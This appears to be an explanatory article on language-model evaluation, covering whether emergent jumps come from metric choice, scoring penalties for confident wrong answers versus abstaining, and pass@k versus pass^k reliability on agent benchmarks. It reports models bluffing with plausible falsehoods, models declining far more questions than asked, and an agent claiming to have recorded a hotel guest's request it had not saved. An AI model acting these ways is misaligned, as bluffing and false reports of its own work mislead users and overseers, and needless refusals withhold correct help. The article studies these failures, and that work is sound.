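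For the last test, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Other networks classified handwritten characters or digits, and their accuracy on single images improved smoothly with size. The pass rate rose much more steeply when a pass required classifying every image in a group of up to five correctly.

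These experiments show that a scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a sudden jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Whether the smoother measure is the right one

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) objects to changing the metric because a smooth curve on another metric doesn't remove the jump in the one people care about. Someone who needs correct code wants to know when a model will start to produce it, and they can't work that out from a steady fall in wrong tokens without a formula connecting the two.

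Token edit distance is also a poor measure of arithmetic. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A model could improve on this metric by learning what sums usually look like, without getting better at adding.

Choosing a metric after seeing the results makes it easy to get a curve of whatever shape one wants. Researchers did this deliberately in the image experiments to create jumps, and a skeptic could do it to remove them. The scale of a graph also affects how sudden a rise looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo plotted the results from their larger test sets on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like part of a steady increase. Berti and colleagues still call that rise a jump. Both descriptions are accurate, since the logarithmic axis shows whether the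 growth is regular and a linear axis shows how much more often the model succeeds.

It can be unclear whether a metric is smooth. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden rise in French-to-English translation, measured by BLEU, as evidence that jumps occur under continuous metrics. But BLEU multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so it is zero if no four-word sequence matches. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, BLEU changed sharply with small changes in per-token accuracy, so the translation result is weak evidence against their argument.

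Wei and colleagues had already considered the effect of exact match in 2022. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved among small models whose scores were still flat, which supports the idea that exact match can hide progress. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct.

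### Thresholds under continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies throughout training on 12 datasets in English and Chinese. When they plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size, the three models fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems), performance stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

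"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" repeated its MMLU and C-Eval analysis with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold in pre-training loss remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but that can happen without a model learning any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). One that gives 0.7 to an option chosen at random and 0.1 to each of the others averages 1.02. The second model can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its guesses, and only a score below 0.75 shows any knowledge of the answers.

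Du and colleagues' result counts against the view that all thresholds come from the metric. But performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend rather than jump. They didn't repeat their continuous-metric check on GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could explain the flat stretch. The value 2.2 also applies only to their training data and tokenizer.

A model's loss on the correct answer may improve steadily while its multiple-choice scores, even continuous ones, do not. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced this to the probability that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.02, but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.005 to 0.03. It now fails the question even though it has become better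 at predicting the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute on about 90% of questions. When the researchers instead measured the right answer's share of the probability given to all the options, the correlation was that high on only about 40% of questions. The Brier score did no better. These results qualify the 2023 paper, which has the same lead author, because a continuous metric may be no easier to predict.

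Measured ability can also depend on a model's random starting point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small Qwen model to 80 different random starting points and trained each version on the same mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the versions split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. With a model three times the size, every version learned the format.

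A graph with one model at each size can show a jump only because the smaller model's training run failed by chance and the larger one's didn't. In separate experiments on addition, the share of successful training runs mostly rose gradually with size, while the most common result jumped. The MMLU result also suggests that some apparent gains in knowledge are really gains in giving a valid answer.

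In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt changes in the probability of a single token, which neither exact-match scoring nor a cutoff can cause. They followed small Pythia models through training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same point, the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers transferred these attention patterns into the copy from just before the jump, that copy showed most of the improvement.

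Abrupt changes during training are compatible with the premise that per-token accuracy improves smoothly, because an average can be smooth when its parts are not. If a model learns a thousand small skills abruptly at a thousand different times, its average loss will fall steadily. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found such changes by grouping examples whose loss fell at the same time. In a model learning addition, they isolated the skill of carrying a digit. However, the largest Pythia model in the 2026 study had only 410 million parameters, and an abrupt change during training doesn't imply an abrupt change between one model size and the next.

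By contrast, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti and colleagues. Their study covered 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. However, the models differed in design and training data, which would blur a threshold even if each model family had one. Berti and colleagues conclude that score curves can't show whether a jump reflects a real change in the model, and that researchers should look for a mechanism inside the model that explains the ability. Barez, Wu and colleagues reach a similar position in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026). The choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and which of the others reflect a real change inside the model is still unknown.

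### Reading low scores and steep rises

When a model's pass@1 is near zero, even a large improvement may not change its measured score. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a model with a pass@1 of 0.00001 would score zero in 99.8% of runs with one attempt per problem. After a tenfold improvement, it would still score zero in about 98% of them.

Hu and colleagues measured this hidden progress by sampling answers to each problem until one passed, up to about 100,000 times. If the first pass comes on attempt 50,000, the estimated success probability is 1 in 50,000. Success rates were around 1 in 100,000 for their smallest models and rose steadily with model size. From such results, they predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score before training it, with an error of 0.05%. On some other tasks, performance rose faster than their formula allowed, so detecting early progress doesn't guarantee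 an accurate forecast. The method also fails on multiple-choice questions because guesses pass too often.

A steep rise in pass@1 may reflect a new ability or a gradual gain in per-token accuracy, and comparing short and long answers can help distinguish the two. If token errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracy $p$ passes an item with an $L$-token answer with probability $p^L$. At $p = 0.70$, it passes 17% of items with 5-token answers but fewer than 0.1% of those with 20-token answers. If pass@1 rises first on short answers and later on long ones, as the formula predicts, there is no need to assume a new ability. A simultaneous jump at every length would be harder to explain this way.

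In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a jump that probably does reflect new learning. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles in a programming language they had invented. At first it solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing, because no attempt earned a reward. It began to improve when they rewarded the share of tests its programs passed, but progress stalled after about 100 training steps with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before climbing to nearly 100%.

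Partial-credit scores showed early progress that pass@1 missed, but they then plateaued and didn't predict the jump. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proposes that such delays occur while practice on shorter problems keeps building skills needed for longer ones, well before the model solves any of the longer ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that their model discovered a strategy it couldn't carry out before. However, 12,800 failed attempts are compatible with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%, so training may instead have amplified a solution that the model could already produce, but only rarely.

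## Guessing and declining to answer

A binary score such as pass@1 gives the same 0 to a confident falsehood, a near miss and an "I don't know". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. Its grader counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain as not attempted. An engineer could probably work with 25 and would look up the figure if the model said it wasn't certain, but might use 28.0 in a calculation without checking it.

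Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason language models still hallucinate, that is, confidently state plausible falsehoods.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In their proof, the grader gives 1 to at least one plausible answer and 0 to everything else, including every way of declining. The model doesn't know which answer is right but considers some more likely than others.

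1. Declining scores 0 for certain.
2. The expected score of an answer is the probability that it is right.
3. At least one plausible answer is right, so the probabilities of all the plausible answers add up to at least 1.
4. If the number of plausible answers is finite, they can't all have a probability of zero, so at least one has an expected score above 0.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, declining is never the best reply. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name any date and expect 1/365 of a point. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than declining whenever the search finds nothing.

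Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards treat declining to answer. Nine of them, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, use binary marking and give no credit for declining. On SWE-bench, an agent that admits it couldn't fix a bug gets the same 0 as one that submits a broken fix. The exception is WildBench, where a grader scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. But its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some factual errors, so an invented answer may still score higher than "I don't know". Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but developers quote them when they release a model.

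### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model a *confidence target* $t$ along with the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the 2025 paper lists it as 2, which is a slip). A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. At $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the score is plain accuracy.

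Other versions of the rule create the same incentive. Evaluators can give 1 for a right answer, $t$ for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, so at a target of $t = 0.85$ a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong answer scores $-0.85$.

The American SAT once penalized wrong answers, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues build on this old idea by suggesting that penalties be added to the benchmarks people already follow and stated in the question itself. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more than others will do better when the penalty is small and worse when it is large. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle do best at every penalty level by guessing when there is no penalty and being more cautious when there is one.

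### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results of applying the penalty formula to the published percentages.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
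| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Average score, 1-point penalty | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score, 3-point penalty | −0.56 | −2.01 |

The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. With any meaningful penalty for wrong answers, it scores far lower than the newer model. Both models would have scored higher by declining every question, but nobody had told them about a penalty.

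The model that declines may also know more than its accuracy suggests. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the two models again, with and without an instruction to always give their best guess. Without it, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and overtook o4-mini, which stayed about level at 20.2%, so o4-mini's lead on the ordinary test came from its readiness to guess.

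In these results, GPT-5-mini went from declining 63.2% of questions to declining 1.5%. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. These guesses still raise plain accuracy, but declining would score better under a penalty of little more than a tenth of a point per wrong answer.

### Whether pass/fail marking causes falsehoods

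Binary marking rewards guessing as a matter of arithmetic. Whether it also makes models state falsehoods depends on how developers train and choose them, and the evidence for this effect is less direct. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but argues that developers build models to score well on accuracy, which discourages them from adopting methods that make a model more careful.

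Language models start making errors in *pretraining*, when they learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, before anyone marks their answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that this happens even if every sentence in the collection is true. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern links a person to a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Binary marking can therefore explain at most why later training fails to remove such errors.

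Experiments on that later training show that the reward affects how often models give wrong answers. In the usual setup for short questions, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong or uncertain one. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also gave 1 for expressing uncertainty. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely declined before, then declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On the harder science questions of GPQA, it declined 27.5%, and accuracy on attempted questions rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. Overall accuracy fell by less than 15% of its previous value. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

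These experiments changed the training reward, whereas Kalai and colleagues want to change benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a new scoring rule directly changes the training signal only when the benchmark is also used as training data, as GSM8K sometimes is. Otherwise, the rule can affect models only by influencing the decisions of people who read the scores.

In a 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four models answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether their two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. This cut wrong answers for all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok 4. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same method raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46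 to 0.55. It also raised them when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has dropped a method because it lowered accuracy.

There is some evidence that developers can resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which declines to answer half of SimpleQA, while most leaderboards still gave no credit for declining. Bluffing could also have causes other than binary marking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the reward models used in training, which predict how good a reply is, may score long and confident text above accurate text.

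### Whether models follow a stated penalty

A stated penalty helps only if models act on it. In the 2026 experiment, all four models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model scored below zero without the agreement check, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models respond much less to a stated confidence target. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts stated a confidence target as Kalai and colleagues propose. Moon also tried adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain".

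At a target of 0.75, that line raised the average share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the share, but it lowered it by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Some versions also led to inconsistent decisions on individual questions, such as declining at a low target and then answering the same question at a higher one. Up to 40% of the questions got a combination of decisions that no model with fixed beliefs could produce by following the rule.

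The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate how likely their answers were to be right, so Moon gave them that probability. They still barely responded to the target, averaging 0.037 on a scale where 0 means it had no effect and 1 means they followed it exactly. A jump in "I don't know" replies may therefore show only that a model responds to being allowed to decline.

Ordinary software can apply the target instead, by comparing it with an estimate of the model's confidence. This guarantees that a higher target never leads to more answers, but the method needs good estimates. When Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the scores at a target of 0.75 fell below those from the "I abstain" instruction.

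### Rankings when errors cost points

*AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. If $c$ is the number of right answers, $i$ the number of wrong ones and $n$ the number of questions, the score is

$$100\times\frac{c-i}{n}.$$

Partially correct answers and declined questions add nothing to the score. Jackson and colleagues also report a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right.

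In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% of the questions correctly but had the highest score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had only 16% accuracy, but its hallucination rate of 26% implies a score of about −6, ahead of GPT-5. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

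Leading models have since improved a great deal, but the two rankings still differ. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026 with harder questions, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but comes third on the penalized score with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest penalized score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong, compared with 22% for Claude.

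The hallucination rate can mislead when reported alone. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the benchmark, at 1%. A model that always declines to answer has a rate of 0% but is useless. Calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy, has a similar weakness. It measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, so a model that gets every question wrong with 0% stated confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero.

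General rankings have also begun to penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives *AA-Omniscience* a 15% weight in its main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Its index for models that make decisions includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline, which the original exam doesn't reward.

### Choosing the price

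Whoever sets a penalty must decide how bad a wrong answer is. *AA-Omniscience* deducts 1 point, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points, which raises the threshold to 80%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested prompts with penalties of up to 100 points, and at 100 points the threshold is about 99%.

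The size of the penalty can decide which model ranks higher. By the percentages above, Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 if a wrong answer loses more than about half a point, and lower if it loses less. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the use. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little harm, while a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. They suggest testing each model at several stated penalties, so that no one has to agree on one.

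Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers makes a test fairer but less realistic, since users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* therefore doesn't tell the systems about its penalty. It measures how readily the systems, as sold, decline to answer, and reports plain accuracy beside the penalized score. Both approaches still classify every reply as right, wrong or declined, and a hedged reply such as "probably 1962, but check" fits none of these categories well.

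Penalties can also make models too cautious. Moon's models were right on 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer, so declining 91% of them withheld many correct answers. Larger models can also decline too often. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions despite instructions to answer whenever it was at least 10% confident. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with an option to decline could produce a model that declined everything.

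## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ in whether they pass the same items in every run, and *pass@k* and *pass^k* help to tell them apart. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at an item passes. Pass^k, which Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, pronounces "pass power k", is the probability that all $k$ attempts pass. Both are averages over items. If attempts are independent, and item $i$ out of $M$ has a success probability of $\rho_i$, then

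$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[1-(1-\rho_i)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho_i^{\,k}.$$

Pass@k and pass^k both equal pass@1 when $k$ is 1. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

### Two models with the same pass@1

In another invented example, Model C always passes half of the items and never passes the rest, while Model D passes each item half the time.

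| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model D | 50% | 6% | 94% |

Extra attempts make no difference to C, because it gets the same result each time. D has a 0.5⁴ chance of passing an item all four times, and the same chance of failing it all four times.

Pass@1 alone doesn't determine these differences. Raising pass@1 to the fourth power gives 6% for both models, which is right for D but far too low for C. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate each measure for each item and then average the results. If pass@1 is $m$, pass^k ranges from $m^k$, when every item is equally hard for the model (as for D), to $m$, when every item is a certain pass or a certain failure (as for C). Pass@k ranges from $m$ (as for C) to $1-(1-m)^k$ (as for D).

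With two attempts, the trade-off between the measures is exact. If $v$ is the variance of the success probabilities across items, then

$$\text{pass}^2=m^2+v,\qquad \text{pass@}2=2m-m^2-v.$$

So if two models have the same pass@1, the one with the higher pass^2 has a lower pass@2 by the same amount.

Both measures describe repeated attempts at the same item. If four requests are drawn at random from a large benchmark, C and D are equally likely to get all four right, with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Their chances differ only when the same request is repeated.

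### Estimating both measures from repeated attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make $k$ attempts at each problem and check whether any passed. Kulal and colleagues did this in 2019, but Chen and colleagues point out that the results can vary a lot from one evaluation to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts at each problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for values of $k$ up to 100.

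Suppose a model makes $n$ attempts at an item and passes $c$ of them. An evaluator could choose $k$ of these attempts in $\binom{n}{k}$ ways. All the chosen attempts are passes in $\binom{c}{k}$ of those groups, and all are failures in $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them. The estimates are the shares of groups with the required result:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

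Each group contains $k$ different, independent attempts, so the chance that they all pass is exactly $\rho^k$. An average over many such groups has the same expected value, even though the groups overlap, so the estimates are *unbiased*, meaning they are right on average over many evaluations.

If a model passes 10 of 20 attempts at a task, there are 15,504 possible groups of $k=5$ attempts. Every attempt passes in 252 of these groups, and every attempt fails in another 252. Pass^5 is therefore 252/15,504, or 1.6%, and pass@5 is 98.4%. A naive estimate that treats the observed pass rate of 0.5 as the true probability gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, for pass^5 and 96.9% for pass@5.

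On average, the naive estimate of pass^k is too high and the naive estimate of pass@k is too low. Suppose, for example, that a model's true success probability is 0.5 and an evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass^2, whose true value is 0.25.

| Passes in two attempts | Chance of this result | Naive estimate of pass^2 | Unbiased estimate of pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
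| 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 37.5% | 25% |

The naive method in effect draws attempts with replacement, so it can pick the same attempt twice. A repeated attempt always has the same result, which makes all-pass and all-fail groups look more common than they are. The extra all-pass groups raise the estimate of pass^k, and the extra all-fail groups lower the estimate of pass@k. In the example above, the naive estimate of pass@2 averages 62.5%, while the true value is 75%.

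Schmid's explainer and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) still define pass^k with the naive formula, although the explainer gives the unbiased formula for pass@k. The difference is small when $n$ is much larger than $k$. In Schmid's example, an agent that rebooks flights passes 70 of 100 attempts, which gives a naive pass^3 of 34.3% and an unbiased one of 33.9%.

The two formulas diverge when $k$ is close to $n$. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, an agent passes 8 of 10 attempts. The unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while the naive estimate is 16.8%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten attempts are too few to support that interpretation. With $n=10$ and $k=8$, the unbiased estimate can only be 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. For an agent whose true success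 probability is 0.8, the estimate averages 16.8% over many evaluations, which is the true pass^8, but any one evaluation may be far off.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate of pass^k for one item:

$$\text{Var}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\left(\rho^{2k-j}-\rho^{2k}\right),\qquad w_j=\binom{k}{j}\binom{n-k}{k-j}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that two randomly chosen groups of $k$ attempts share exactly $j$ attempts. For the *AgentWorld* example, the formula gives a standard error of 30 percentage points. With 100 attempts, it would be about 7 points. Replacing $\rho$ with $1-\rho$ gives the variance for pass@k.

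The formulas also require separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that counted the unit tests within one attempt as separate attempts. If a program passed 4 of its 10 tests, the tool reported a pass@5 of 97.6%. If it passed 2 of 5, the tool reported 100%, even though in both cases the model had made only one attempt at the item and failed.

### Pass^k and customer service

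Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a customer service benchmark from the AI company Sierra. An agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses software tools to handle the request under a set of company rules. The grader then checks whether the database is in the correct state. One working program among several may be enough for code generation, but a customer service agent needs to handle the same request properly for every customer who makes it.

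GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, had a pass@1 of 61.2% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. If it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, as model C does, its pass^8 would also have been 61.2%. So it must have passed many tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, which suggests that much of the variation began with the customer's replies.

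### Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox repeats this kind of test with newer models and a wider range of work. Its 507 tasks, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, are set in five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The tasks take an average of four to nine actions, depending on the company. Each company has its own policy manual, the longest of which is nearly 3,700 words.

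Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, so the guest would discover the failure at check-in. To pass, the agent must record the preference, close the support ticket with the right resolution, and tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. All 507 tasks have a database check, and 30 also have a check on the agent's final message.

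Eighteen models attempted each task 20 times, which makes 10,140 attempts per model. Every attempt began with a fresh copy of the records. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20, as published | Tasks always passed | pass@20 | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 79.1% | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 91.1% | 45 |
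| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% | 82 | 86.8% | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% | 102 | 88.6% | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 71.0% | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 93.9% | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 89.4% | 54 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0 | 46.0% | 274 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, but GPT-6 Astra resembles model C and Kimi K3 resembles model D. GPT-6 Astra passed some attempts and failed others on 129 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi K3. On those tasks, each model passed roughly half of its attempts.

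Chance is unlikely to explain the contrast. The 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 overlap almost completely, at 54.3% to 62.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 54.3% to 60.4% for Kimi K3. The intervals for pass^20 do not overlap, at 42.6% to 51.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.4% to 20.8% for Kimi K3.

The choice of measure also changes the ranking. GPT-6 Astra is fifth of the 18 models on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Kimi K3 is sixth on pass@1 and first on pass@20. Claude Opus 5 is first on pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20.

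Kimi K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so in the same setting it passed at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed. The verdicts don't show whether GPT-6 Astra misunderstood the rules, mishandled a tool or chose an outcome that the grader didn't accept. Each task has only one accepted final state, and reviewers tried to remove tasks with more than one defensible outcome.

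Most of the published pass^20 figures come from the naive formula. With 20 attempts and $k=20$, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that a model passed all 20 times. That share is 45.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 13.4% for Kimi K3, compared with the published 46.9% and 17.6%. The naive formula gives a task with 19 passes 0.95²⁰, or 36%, while the unbiased estimate gives it zero. Grok 4.3 has a published pass^20 of 0.7%, although it didn't pass any task all 20 times.

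GPT-5.4 has two published pass^20 values, apparently for the same attempts. Microsoft reports 25.25% (128 of 507 tasks), and *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 30.62%. Both list the same pass@1, pass@20 and numbers of tasks always and never passed. Claude Opus 5's figure in the paper is exactly 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the unbiased formula, unlike the figures in the other rows. The order of the top five models is the same either way.

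*One Success Isn't Reliability* defends the naive formula by arguing that the unbiased one gives zero to every task with fewer than 20 passes, so it can't separate weak models on hard tasks. This is a drawback for a single task, but it matters less for an average over 507 tasks because the standard error of the unbiased figure is at most about 2 points. A smaller $k$ would separate weak models without the bias.

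Pass@k and pass^k can also show what training has changed. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning on separate tasks of the same kind, and its pass@1 rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. According to Milletarì and Kundu, pass^k also rose, but pass@5 didn't change significantly and pass@20 barely changed. They conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already pass. But the model had already passed 89% of the tasks at least once before this training, which left little room for pass@20 to improve. Although the average pass rate rose, the observed rate fell on 126 tasks, compared with 291 where it rose and 90 where it stayed the same. Some of these changes are noise.

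Other benchmarks show a similar gap between occasional and repeated success. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks and finds that recent gains in ability have brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton's *Key Findings* page calls the gap between pass@k and pass^k substantial for every model.

### Which measure fits which use

Pass@k is useful when a reliable checker can pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 77.5% when they used the unit tests to choose from 100 samples. When they instead chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%, a gain only about a sixth as large.

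The best sampling settings for pass@k may not be the best for pass@1. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples, which makes it more likely that at least one will work. If each score is measured at its own best temperature, the two scores therefore reflect different per-sample success probabilities.

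*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends pass@k for generating code or ideas, where a person can choose the best of several outputs. This is reasonable when the outputs are quick to check, as with five slogans, but less so for five contracts. Pass@k also means little when a model can pass by guessing. Random guessing on a question with four options has a pass@20 of 99.7%.

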